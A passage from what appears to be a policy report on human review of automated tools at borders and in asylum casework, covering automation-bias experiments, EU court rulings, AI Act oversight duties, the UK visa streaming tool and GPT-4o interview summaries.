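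The participants in the time-pressure experiment came nowhere near these ratios. They gave a first answer, saw the system's verdict and then gave a final answer. By a rough calculation from the published figures, when the system disagreed with them, they switched to its verdict about half the time when it was right and about 40% of the time when it was wrong. Their confidence in their first answer mattered much more than whether the system was right. They changed about 30% of the answers they had called guesses and under 7% of those they had called definite, and these rates were nearly the same for good and bad advice. The test was harder than an officer's desk work in one respect, because the participants could not look at the photographs again after seeing the verdict.

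### What the verdict does to the reviewer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) found that it does not come from reviewers lazily reading the verdict instead of studying the face. They gave volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper and analysed the answers of 343 people. Some saw no labels. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or by another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of this group and "different people" for the other half.

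When two photographs showed different people, volunteers wrongly matched them 25% of the time under a "same" label, 17% under a "different" label and 19% with no label. When the photographs showed the same person, volunteers recognised this 72%, 66% and 70% of the time. Howard and colleagues then used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. If *H* is the share of true matches that people accept and *F* the share of false ones, then

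sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and criterion = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. Sensitivity was 1.24 under "same" labels and 1.38 under "different" labels, a difference within the margin of error. The criterion moved from 0.05 to 0.27. So the volunteers saw the faces about equally well under both labels, but demanded less resemblance when somebody had already told them it was a match. Telling officers to look more carefully would therefore miss the problem.

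The label had the same effect whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's. So a second officer who can see a colleague's conclusion is not much of an independent check.

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) imitated the screen of an eGate supervisor. In each of three experiments, 30 students compared 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 showed different people. Coloured labels gave the supposed answer. In the first two experiments, the labels were right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest.

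- Students whom the researchers told to ignore the labels spotted 69% of the different-person pairs with a right label and 61% of those with a wrong one.
- Students whom they told to check the labels spotted 70% and 48%. For pairs marked "unresolved" the figure was 69%, so a right label hardly helped them to spot an impostor, while a wrong one did a lot of harm.
- In the last experiment the labels contained no errors for the first two thirds of the task. When wrong labels then appeared, the gap grew to 39 percentage points.

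The 39 points are a rough estimate, because each student saw only one wrongly labelled impostor in the final part. But like the students, an eGate supervisor sees a long run of correct verdicts, and may have to watch up to seven gates. The labels in the first two experiments were also wrong far more often than a modern gate would be, which probably made the students more sceptical than a supervisor is.

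In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), the system made no mistakes. The researchers told the Londoners who took part that it had been over 99.9% accurate in tests and that about one pair of faces in ten would show different people. Participants improved with its help, but none got everything right, because they kept overruling it.

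Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. Border officers might do better, though the Australian passport officers who checked lists of similar faces did no better than students. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* concludes that, in such conditions, an algorithm's benchmark score should be halved to estimate the accuracy of the whole system.

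### Baggage screeners and misplaced alarms

Some of the evidence from professional airport security screeners is encouraging. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 baggage screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99. The screeners had up to 15 seconds for each of 534 X-ray images, about a quarter of which contained a bomb, a gun or a knife. Software drew a red frame around anything that might be an explosive. It marked 75% of the bombs and gave a false alarm on 7% of the other bags.

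Each group of screeners found between 90% and 93% of the bombs. Even if they found every bomb the software marked, they must also have found at least 60% of the ones it missed. They could usually tell correct alarms from false ones. The screeners were trained, knew the objects they were looking for, and had something to look at besides the software's output.

Screeners did worse when the software drew a frame around a harmless object in a bag that had a knife somewhere else. Screeners who got these misplaced alarms detected knives at a rate about 8 percentage points lower than screeners whose false alarms were all on harmless bags. The frame may have drawn their attention away from the rest of the image, or they may have stopped searching once they had dealt with it. Similarly, an officer in a second-line interview whose screen shows "possible overstay" might spend ten minutes on a traveller's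 bank statement and not notice that the man beside the traveller is answering all the questions for her.

Huegli and colleagues recommend that staff send every bag with an alarm to a second search, while screeners keep checking the images for anything the software missed. Screeners could then no longer dismiss an alarm, which makes sense when the second search takes a few minutes and shows whether the alarm was right. The same rule suits containers if customs has enough staff. Applying it to the risk tool in the earlier example would send 9,999 harmless travellers to a second-line check, along with the 90 real targets.

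### When nearly every flag is wrong

Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. Huegli and colleagues describe the "cry wolf" effect, in which staff who see many false alarms begin to ignore alarms in general. In their experiment, 48 of 80 alarms were right, whereas only one flag in 112 is right in the border example. An officer who works through risk flags is therefore likely to dismiss too many, while an eGate's supervisor is likely to accept too many of its decisions because they are nearly always right.

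People also miss things simply because those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known result, by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. When they reduced the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%. Real threats appear in well below 1% of airport bags, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

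In the border example, 0.89% of the flagged travellers are real targets, which is close to Wolfe's 1%. If reviewers missed 30% of the 90 targets the tool flagged, they would wrongly clear 27, and the tool and reviewers together would catch 63 of the 100 targets. If they missed 7%, they would wrongly clear about six. These figures are only illustrations, because interviewing a traveller is a different task from scanning a picture. Still, an authority that reports its tool's 90% detection rate without counting the targets reviewers wrongly clear is probably overstating how many it catches.

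Review also does not catch false negatives. The ten targets that the tool missed never reach an officer, and neither do applications that a machine wrongly approves, so only random checks could find them.

### Overseeing a discriminatory tool

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a biased recommendation. They had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions. Some got advice from a system that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether it was biased or not.

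The overseers departed from the system's advice almost half of the time, but no more often when the advice was discriminatory. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team that summarised the results, the fair system made decisions less biased by gender but did not remove the bias altogether. Correcting the system therefore helped more than relying on its overseers, although the overseers' own prejudices remained.

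Officers reviewing individual cases can miss discrimination because it is usually a pattern across many cases. Suppose a visa tool flags 12% of Ghanaian nurses and 4% of equally qualified nurses from elsewhere. An officer who opens one nurse's file sees one flag with a plausible reason. She would need the figures for thousands of files to know that anything was wrong, and collecting those figures is the authority's responsibility.

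Scores can also change how the evidence looks to a reviewer. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a criminal's face with three candidates whom software had supposedly found. They assigned the confidence scores at random, yet participants rated the candidate with a high score as looking most like the criminal. Randomly assigned biographical details that suggested guilt had the same effect, and participants chose the wrong person most often after reading them. An officer comparing a face with a watchlist photograph should therefore do so before reading what the person on the list has done.

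### What reviewers do in practice

The best field evidence for human review comes from the EU's screening of airline passengers, where analysts discard about four in five hits. Out of every million passengers in 2019, analysts reviewed hits on 5,900 and discarded 4,800 of them.

That certainly spared many people a police check, and it shows that these analysts do not just click "confirm". It is weaker evidence that they judge well, because an officer in the border example who cleared all 10,089 flags without reading them would be right 99% of the time and would still let every target go. Crediting the analysts with skill would require knowing how many of the 4,800 were harmless.

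The EU's Court of Justice made this review a condition of the scheme in June 2022, when it upheld the directive on passenger name records but interpreted it narrowly (case C-817/19). Member states must give analysts clear rules and objective criteria for checking whether a hit concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing is free of discrimination. Analysts must document their reviews. They may not pass on a hit unless they find enough to support a reasonable suspicion, and the authorities that receive hits must prefer the result of the individual review to that of the machine.

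The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their assessment criteria, or the weight given to each criterion, without human intervention or review, because the directive requires criteria that are set in advance. It added that an analyst can't review a hit if nobody can work out why the program produced it. Read literally, the ruling doesn't rule out a model that learns from old data and then stays fixed until staff have examined a new version, as Canada's machine-learned rules do. But the Court's second reason also applies to a fixed model if it is too complicated for an analyst to follow.

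Human review worked less well in American immigration detention. Officers could override the risk tool that helps decide whom to detain before a hearing, but they did so unevenly. After officials adjusted the tool so that it effectively could no longer recommend release, a low-risk person could get out at this stage only through an override, so release depended on which officer had the file. Officers were also being asked to correct a change their superiors had made deliberately, so those who overrode the tool often were disagreeing with management as well.

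Some errors are in the text of a decision and are easy to catch. A Canadian letter refusing residence in 2026 reportedly listed job duties that were not in the application. An officer has no simple way to check a face-match score, but anyone who compared this letter with the application could have seen the error. Whether a program or a person invented the duties, requiring someone to reopen the application before signing would help more here than training in automation bias.

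Such rules take time. If officers spend five minutes on each of the 10,089 flags, they need about 840 hours, or more than nine hours for every real target on the list. If the million travellers arrived in one week, the authority would need about 22 officers working 37.5 hours each and doing nothing else. With five officers, each flag would get just over a minute, and a manager could still report that a person had reviewed every case.

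### Article 14 of the AI Act

For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty once its postponed rules apply. Under Article 14, developers must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must build the necessary measures into it or tell the authority which ones to adopt. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

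- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output,
- stop it safely.

Article 26 adds that the authority must give this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles cover much of what a reviewer needs, but they do not specify how long she should have for a case or what share of the system's errors she should catch. An authority could therefore formally comply while giving the five officers one minute per flag. The duty to remain aware of automation bias is probably the least useful requirement. Fysh and Bindemann's students knew that some labels were wrong, but the labels swayed them even when they tried to ignore them.

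The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras in an arrivals hall that compare passing faces with a watchlist. The agency may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover an eGate that only checks a traveller against her own passport, because the eGate verifies an identity she has claimed.

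The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception could remove much of the rule's effect, because these are the fields in which a state is most likely to search faces against a watchlist.

When face pairs were labelled "same", volunteers tested by Howard and colleagues accepted 25% of false matches and 72% of true ones. If two officers had the same acceptance rates and erred independently, both would confirm only 6% of false matches and 52% of true ones. Requiring both to agree would therefore protect many innocent travellers but let nearly half of the wanted people through. Trained officers with good photographs should do much better than volunteers judging 12 deliberately difficult pairs. However, their errors would overlap more than this calculation assumes, since nearly everybody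 misjudges some faces.

A government that worries about losing suspects has a reasonable concern, but it can address it without dropping the second person's check. A law could let one officer hold a traveller for a few minutes while a colleague elsewhere compares the two photographs, and forbid any further action until the colleague agrees. The colleague shouldn't know what the first officer concluded, or the two would hardly be checking "separately".

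### Deciding before seeing the score

A common proposal is to have officers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This keeps the machine's verdict from influencing their first judgement, but they can still give in to a wrong verdict afterwards or reject a correct one. The participants in the time-pressure experiment all answered first, and many still abandoned right answers for wrong ones. The Londoners also answered first, and often overruled a system that was always right.

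The officer's first judgement is more useful if the officer can't change it. Howard and colleagues point to workflows in which an examiner and an algorithm decide independently and a third party combines the results. Research on forensic examiners has found large gains from this. Suppose an officer is right 80% of the time and a system 95%, and that their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 77% of cases, and nearly 99% of those decisions will be right. The other 23% can go to a specialist, perhaps a super-recogniser, who would do very well on face tests. This process is more accurate than the system alone if the specialist gets more than about 83% of the disputed cases right.

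In practice the gain would be smaller. Mueller and colleagues note that people and face recognition systems tend to err on the same pairs, so they will sometimes agree on a wrong verdict. The arrangement also requires an officer to examine every case before she knows whether the machine's result is uncertain, which makes it better suited to residence applications than to a queue of 300 passengers.

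The way a machine presents its result also affects reviewers' judgement. Mueller and colleagues showed one group of Londoners a bare "match" or "mismatch" and another group a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the dividing line. Both groups were about equally good at telling the pairs of faces apart. But those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "match" and too confident about difficult pairs, while those who saw the score were more careful when it was near 0.5. A border force could adopt similarity scores cheaply at its face-matching desks. Extending the approach to credibility scores for travellers' answers would be a mistake, because nobody has shown that a high credibility score means anything.

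### Seeded test cases

People miss rare targets partly because they have stopped expecting any, so a supervisor can add cases with known answers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including pairs of searchers and forced delays, and that only one increased the detection of rare targets. That remedy inserted short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms.

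In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread the test cases through the work instead. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the real displays. Adding 50 displays, each with a T and feedback afterwards, helped one group find more of the real Ts. Showing the extra displays in bursts helped the other group about as much, and this time false alarms did not increase.

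In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit depended on how often that letter appeared in the test cases. Eye tracking suggested that this was because their eyes went more readily to shapes like the ones they had been shown. They did not examine more of the display. A visa office that seeds its files with forged bank statements may therefore get better at noticing those forgeries but no better at noticing that the software has confused two applicants with the same name. To train reviewers to catch such errors, it would have to seed wrong matches, invented facts and mistaken flags, and change the mixture as the software's faults change.

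Some evidence from medicine is contrary. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Because the comparison was with a second reader, this hardly shows that test cases are useless, and they are much cheaper. Too many test cases could do harm, though. A reviewer who comes to expect the machine to be wrong one time in five will overturn more of its correct verdicts, as the students in Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment did with roughly a quarter of the correct labels.

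### Time and authority to disagree

More time helps reviewers only a little if they have nothing new to look at. In the time-pressure experiment, people who saw each pair for ten seconds instead of two raised their final accuracy only from 77.6% to 79.8%. An officer who has only a risk score with no explanation would probably gain little from having five minutes instead of one. The extra time is useful if the officer can open the record behind a flag, telephone the office that entered it, or ask the traveller whether she has ever lived at the address on the screen. An authority that wants real review should therefore first decide what reviewers are supposed to check, then time some officers doing it, and then work out how many flags its staff can handle. If the tool produces more flags than that, the authority can raise the threshold for a flag or hire more people.

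It should also choose reviewers by testing them. In Carragher and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence in their ability to match faces was almost unrelated to how well they did. Those who trusted the system more than themselves gained the most from it, as one would expect with a system that is right 95% of the time. If the system were bad, the same people would presumably make the most mistakes.

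Finally, disagreeing with the machine must be no harder or riskier for the officer than agreeing. If she needs a supervisor's signature to clear a flag but not to confirm it, she will confirm doubtful flags at the end of a long shift. The Court's rule that the analyst's review takes precedence over the machine's result gives her legal backing, but she also needs to know her manager won't count her overrides against her. One remedy is to require a short written reason for either choice. At 30 seconds a flag, that would add about 84 hours to the 840.

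## Whether sorting and summarising settle a case before an officer decides

Even an officer with ample time and authority can judge only the file in front of her. Software now often determines when she receives that file, what label it carries and how much of it she reads. Border agencies say these tools only put the work in order and leave every decision open. Critics reply that the sorting determines how closely an officer looks and what she expects to find, and therefore most of the outcome.

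### Green, amber and red

The UK's visa streaming tool is a useful example because inspectors published figures on it while it was running. UK Visas and Immigration (UKVI), the Home Office's visa arm, began rolling it out in 2015, and the Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration described it in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017). After a clerk entered an application, the tool worked through a series of yes-or-no questions and gave it one of three ratings. Green meant low risk, often with evidence that the applicant had complied with visa rules before. Amber meant the evidence was limited or evenly balanced. Red meant the applicant's circumstances made a refusal more likely. Palmiotto notes that nationality was one of the factors.

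UKVI gave the tool data on known abuses, such as visitors breaking the conditions of their visas, and updated it with intelligence and officers' feedback. Offices abroad could adapt it to local conditions. The Istanbul office updated its version more often than Croydon did, and its staff had less confidence in it. When the tool in Croydon temporarily lost just one question, some green cases turned amber, and officers had to do the extra checks required for amber and red files, such as verifying documents or telephoning an employer.

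An officer made every decision, but the rating determined roughly how long she had to make it. These are Croydon's figures for visitor visas in January and February 2017, with its daily targets. The last column shows the time available for each file at the target rate in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift.

| Rating | Applications | Issued | Refused | Target per officer per day | Minutes per file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
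| Green | 13,560 | 96.36% | 3.64% | 75 | 6 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.08% | 18.92% | 35 | 13 |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.59% | 51.41% | 25 | 18 |

Officers did not refuse red applications automatically. Nearly half of the red applicants got their visas, and EIN, an immigration law information service, reports that a later inspection under the Chief Inspector, David Bolt, reached the same conclusion. But officers refused red applicants 14 times as often as green ones. A tool that was good at picking out weak applications would produce such a gap, and the ratings might also have caused part of it by making officers suspicious. Issue rates can't separate these effects. For settlement visas, Croydon issued a higher share of red applications (72.22%) than of amber ones (62.5%). Either the tool sorted these applications badly or there were very few of them (the percentages equal 13 in 18 and 5 in 8).

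Staff told inspectors they knew that the rating was only a guide. Yet when inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to defend them by pointing to the rating. Managers did not have to review decisions that matched the rating, except as part of general quality checks. Over the two months, more than 3,600 decisions went against the rating, most of them visas issued to red applicants, and Croydon had five managers to check them. So an officer usually made more work for her manager by giving a red applicant a visa than by refusing one. Wrong refusals of red applicants were therefore among the mistakes that the office was least likely to find.

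Refusals could also feed back into the ratings. Suppose that UKVI rates a nationality red whenever officers refuse more than 15% of its applicants, and that under ordinary scrutiny officers would refuse 12%. In one quarter the rate reaches 16% by chance, and the nationality turns red. Officers now spend longer on each file and expect to find something wrong, so they refuse 18%. The rate stays above 15%, and the nationality stays red, although the applicants have not changed. Updating the tool with officers' feedback leaves it open to this feedback loop. Records of visitors who broke the rules are better data, but they too depend on whom enforcement teams check.

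The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and rights, challenged the tool in court as discriminatory. The Home Office scrapped it in 2020, according to Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*. The case ended without a judgment, so no court decided whether the ratings were unlawful or how far they had influenced officers. UKVI probably did not know the extent of that influence either. ICIBI's *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* found that UKVI had not systematically compared the quality of decisions before and after it moved visa work into fewer offices.

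### Sorting by complexity and by priority

Canada's visitor-visa tool avoids one of these faults. It sorts the harder applications by complexity, so officers have no red label to point to when they refuse someone. Officers may still grow more suspicious once the easy files are gone, and Croydon's figures suggest how much the mix of files could change. Croydon refused 19% of all visitor applications in those two months, but if a machine had approved every green file, officers would have refused about 40% of the rest.

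The Home Office now has a tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), that sorts people already in the country. The Justice Gap's *Migrants’ rights campaigners call for end to use of ‘robo-caseworker’ AI tool* reports that IPIC recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or for enforcement action. Its inputs include ethnicity, health markers and criminal convictions. Officials say it makes enforcement easier and more effective. The campaign group Privacy International, which obtained documents about the tool under freedom of information law, expects officers to rubber-stamp its recommendations because accepting one is much easier than examining it critically and rejecting it.

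The order in which a tool like this ranks cases can determine which people officers act on. Suppose enforcement teams have 20,000 cases and can take up 2,000 a year. A man the tool ranks 500th gets a visit and a man it ranks 15,000th does not, although no officer has compared them or decided to leave anyone alone. Officers can't detect a poor ranking by reviewing the recommendations, because they never see the people the tool passed over.

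The Home Office could at least publish how often officers reject IPIC's recommendations, broken down by nationality. Instead, officials have cited national security when refusing or redacting information about such tools, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, which retells a Guardian story about an Open Rights Group report.

The tool that marks couples red or green to find sham marriages shows what triage can cost people before anyone decides against them. openDemocracy's *Thousands of couples face ‘humiliating’ Home Office sham marriage checks* reports that registry offices referred 107,432 cases between 2016 and 2022. The Home Office dropped about 92,000 of them within the normal 28-day waiting period, sorting them by hand at first and partly by software from 2019. It held up the other 15,000 for ten weeks while officials investigated, which often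 meant questioning the partners separately. It found 1,319 sham marriages. Even if all of these were among the 15,000, more than nine in ten of the investigated couples had a marriage that officials did not find to be a sham. (The referrals also led to 2,211 deportations, so some investigations evidently turned up other offences.)

Being sorted into the group for investigation can force a couple to postpone their wedding and answer questions about their private life, even if they never receive an adverse decision. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, found that marriages involving an Albanian were almost twice as likely to lead to an investigation as those involving a Bangladeshi, the next most investigated nationality. As with the visa ratings, this could reflect a real difference or a biased tool.

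### Summaries of asylum interviews

Unlike a rating, which leaves the file unchanged, a summary replaces part of what the officer reads. UK asylum caseworkers have two tools that use GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing from the Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses applicants' interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search uses the Home Office's notes on conditions in other countries to answer caseworkers' questions. The search tool came into full use in July 2025 and the summarisation tool in April 2026.

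The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the results of pilots that ran between May and December 2024.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworkers with and without the tool | 60 and 15, then 45 and 15 | 50 and 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
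| Faulty output | 9% of summaries | No error rate given |
| Users' doubts | 23% not fully confident | 5% not confident |

The time savings are useful if they are real. Saving an hour on each of the 62,171 cases waiting for an initial decision at the end of September 2025 would free about 39 full-time caseworkers for a year. But the measured savings are rough, because caseworkers logged their own times and the Home Office chose offices based on availability. The doubts about the summaries come from a survey that only 26 users answered, so 23% is six people. Eleven of the 26 thought that the summary gave the right amount of information, and 17 wanted to go on using it.

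The 9% is more worrying. Specialists removed wrong or incomplete summaries before caseworkers saw them, so the pilot shows how often the tool failed but not what a caseworker does with a faulty summary. At the same rate, about 5,600 of the 62,171 waiting cases would get a faulty summary. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but omissions are hard to spot in a summary that reads well, whichever model wrote it.

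In April 2026 an MP asked how the department would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers. Norris (2026), a Home Office minister, replied in *Asylum*, a written answer, that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. He added that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. Caseworkers can report the search tool's errors to a dedicated inbox, he said, and a similar arrangement will follow for summaries. He did not say that specialists would continue to check summaries first. The main safeguard is now the caseworker's own reading of the transcript, which the tool is meant to speed up.

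### The legal opinion and the Home Office's reply

That tension is central to Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the campaign group commissioned and published in March. The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson wrote it, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*. They advise that aspects of the tools' use are likely to be unlawful. The opinion is advice to one side, and no court has tested it.

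English courts require asylum decision-makers to take everything material into account. The barristers say that both tools may filter out a fact the law requires the caseworker to weigh, because the tools write new text instead of pointing to passages in the original. The barristers cite research in which language models neglected the middle of long texts and struggled with ambiguity and with things a speaker only implied. Suppose that an applicant mentions on page 31, while answering a question about his job, that the police had asked a neighbour where he was. A summary could leave this out even if every sentence in it were true. If the caseworker relied on that summary and refused him, she would have failed to consider relevant evidence, so the refusal could be unlawful.

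The barristers doubt that the tool could save any time if caseworkers read the whole transcript to check the summary, so they suspect that caseworkers don't read it all. This argument is clever but not quite conclusive. In the pilot, the tool saved 23 minutes, or 32% of the usual reviewing time, so reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. A caseworker could read most transcripts in 49 minutes. She might save time by using the summary to remind herself of a case she had already read, and some users did describe it as a refresher. But the Home Office hasn't shown that this is what happened, and a caseworker with a long queue could easily stop reading the original.

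The pilot's evidence on the quality of decisions is also thin. Reviewers examined a sample of decisions and upheld a similar share with and without the summaries. They were assessing whether decisions were sound, so the barristers seem to misread this result when they take it to mean only that the two groups reached similar outcomes. But a reviewer could notice a missing fact only by going back to the transcript. The pilot also had too few cases to reveal a modest change in outcomes. If about half of the claims succeeded, the grant rates in the two groups of 334 and 95 cases would have had to differ by about 11 percentage points to stand out from chance. None of the caseworkers interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but the research on automation bias shows that people are poor judges of this.

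The barristers suggest safer options. Software could label the paragraphs of the transcript that mention torture, so that a caseworker could find them and read them in the applicant's own words. The Home Office could rewrite its country notes if they are hard to use, hire more caseworkers, or limit AI to clearly well-founded claims, much as Canada does with simple visa applications. The pilot's summaries didn't give references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple, and some users said the lack of references reduced the time they saved. References would be easy to add and would help a caseworker check what the summary includes, but they wouldn't help find what it leaves out.

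In October 2026 the Home Office responded to renewed criticism by saying that trained specialists make asylum decisions and that AI only helps them process interview records and country information, according to UA.News. The department plans to publish updated results. Alsherif and Deen had already argued that requiring a human signature doesn't resolve the problem, because the tools write the text that the caseworker reads before signing. They want the department to suspend both tools. Their objection is sound, but the case for suspension is incomplete without evidence of how many material facts caseworkers miss when they read 50 pages unaided late in the day, which the Home Office could have measured in the pilot but did not.

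### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's Court of Justice has weakened the defence that the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions doesn't apply to an agency with an officer at the end of the process. It did so in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case, after a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, because the bank that uses the score makes the decision about the loan.

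The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Michalsons quotes the ruling. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the underlying finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court reasoned that if the score were only a preparatory step, the law would apply to the bank's act but not to the score that drove it, and people would lose protection.

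The test is hard to apply to a visa office. Croydon's officers refused about half of the red applicants, well short of "almost all". They approved 96% of the green ones, but would have approved most of those without any rating. The Court did not have to ask what the banks would have done without the score, because it accepted the German court's description of how banks behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

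*Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions* (Biltgen, 2024), a speech by a judge of the Court, describes a much older case about a border database. Spain had refused two Algerian men, both married to Spanish citizens, a visa and entry only because Germany had entered alerts about them in the Schengen Information System. The alerts gave no reasons. In 2006 the Court ruled that Spain should first have checked whether the men were a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. Its adviser in the case, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, wrote that adopting an alert automatically would hand the decision to the authority that issued it. The ruling rested on the rights of EU citizens' relatives, so most travellers can't rely on it, but Kokott's description fits any hit that an officer confirms without asking about the reasons for it.

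### The ETIAS risk indicators

Like the credit score, a hit in ETIAS comes from one body's system and goes to another body for a decision. In *Will AI “Subtly” Take Over Decision-making in the EU Migration Context?*, Gugliotta and Elbi (2024) apply the Court's case law to ETIAS and the Visa Information System. The legislators designed both systems to support officers, but Gugliotta and Elbi expect officers to question the results less and less. They would read the GDPR as prohibiting decisions without meaningful human involvement, as well as fully automated ones.

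Their worry applies more to some hits than to others. Karaiskou and Vavoula, in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, distinguish data matching from risk assessment by profiling. An officer can check whether a matching record concerns this traveller. She has no similar way to check risk indicators, because they come from observations about groups and may have nothing to do with how the applicant has behaved (Csatlós 2024, *Prospective implementation of ai for enhancing European (in)security*).

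Suppose an indicator covers men under 30 from a certain city, of whom 6% overstay, compared with 2% of all applicants. An officer can confirm that an applicant is 26 and lives there, as he stated on his form, but she cannot tell from his file whether he is one of the 6% who will overstay. The ETIAS regulation requires her to assess him individually. If she finds nothing else against him and still refuses, the indicator has in effect settled the case. A sensible safeguard would be a rule that officers may use an indicator as a reason to examine an application more closely, but never as a reason to refuse it.

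Better indicators would help too. Biltgen notes that the Court, in its ruling on airline passenger data, required risk criteria to consider circumstances in a traveller's favour as well as those against him. An ETIAS indicator written to that standard might avoid flagging anyone whose Entry/Exit System record shows that all earlier visits ended on time.

### What the AI Act's guidance exempts

In its guidance on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission treats a risk score or flag about a named traveller as high-risk if officers use it to choose people for second-line checks. This applies even if a person makes the final assessment, because the flag materially influences that assessment. The Commission agrees with the critics of triage on this point. But the Act exempts tools from the high-risk class if they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The guidance gives examples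 of both high-risk and exempt tools.

| Task | High-risk | Can be exempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting visa applications | Ranks applicants by predicted risk of overstaying, using nationality and similar data | Checks that files are complete and assigns them by public, objective criteria |
| Comparing an applicant's statements | Labels differences from earlier statements as credibility concerns | Highlights the literal differences without judging them |
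| Summarising an interview | Assesses credibility or links the account to the legal rules | Writes a neutral summary without suggesting an outcome |

The Commission's treatment of summaries is hard to reconcile with another of its examples, in which a tool that organises a case file can be exempt if it neither ranks the documents by importance nor omits any. Every summary omits things and has to rank what it keeps. Its author may be neutral about the outcome and still leave out the police visit on page 31. The UK is outside the Act, but an EU country could introduce a similar summary tool and argue that it didn't have to meet the high-risk requirements. The Commission would do better to exempt only summaries that link each statement to the transcript, and only where the authority has measured how often they leave out material facts.

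Under the guidance, a rule-based engine is not an AI system by itself, but the combination is high-risk if AI produced the risk indicators that the engine applies to travellers. A fixed set of yes-or-no questions written by officials, which is roughly how the British streaming tool worked, might therefore also fall outside the Act altogether, even though a red rating would matter just as much to the applicant.

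### Sending files without the rating

A visa office could settle much of the argument by hiding the rating in a random sample of files. To separate the effect of the label from that of closer scrutiny, it would have to vary the two independently. With Croydon's volumes, officers could decide 1,000 red files as usual and another 1,000 with the colour removed but the same 18 minutes and document checks. If officers refused fewer in the second group, the label had been causing refusals. A third group of 1,000 red files, also without the colour, would get the time and checks of an average file. The difference between the second and third groups would show how many refusals come from closer scrutiny. Groups of this size would reveal differences of more than about four percentage points.

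Refusals that result from closer scrutiny may be correct, since the extra minutes may expose real forgeries. To test whether the rating distributes scrutiny fairly, the office should also give 1,000 green files the full 18 minutes. If officers then refused 8% of them instead of 3.64%, that would mean green applicants had been spared questions that red applicants had to answer. To test IPIC, officers could review a random sample of the people it had not recommended, mixed in with those it had.

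Summaries need a somewhat different trial. Before anyone decided a claim, independent readers would list the material facts in its transcript. Half of the caseworkers would get a summary, and the readers would then count how many of the listed facts each written decision took into account. This would also show how much caseworkers miss without the tool. With about 2,100 cases in each group, the trial could also detect a change of three percentage points in the grant rate. A trial of that size would use about 7% of the cases that were waiting in September 2025.

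## Whether the person affected can learn of the machine's part and challenge it

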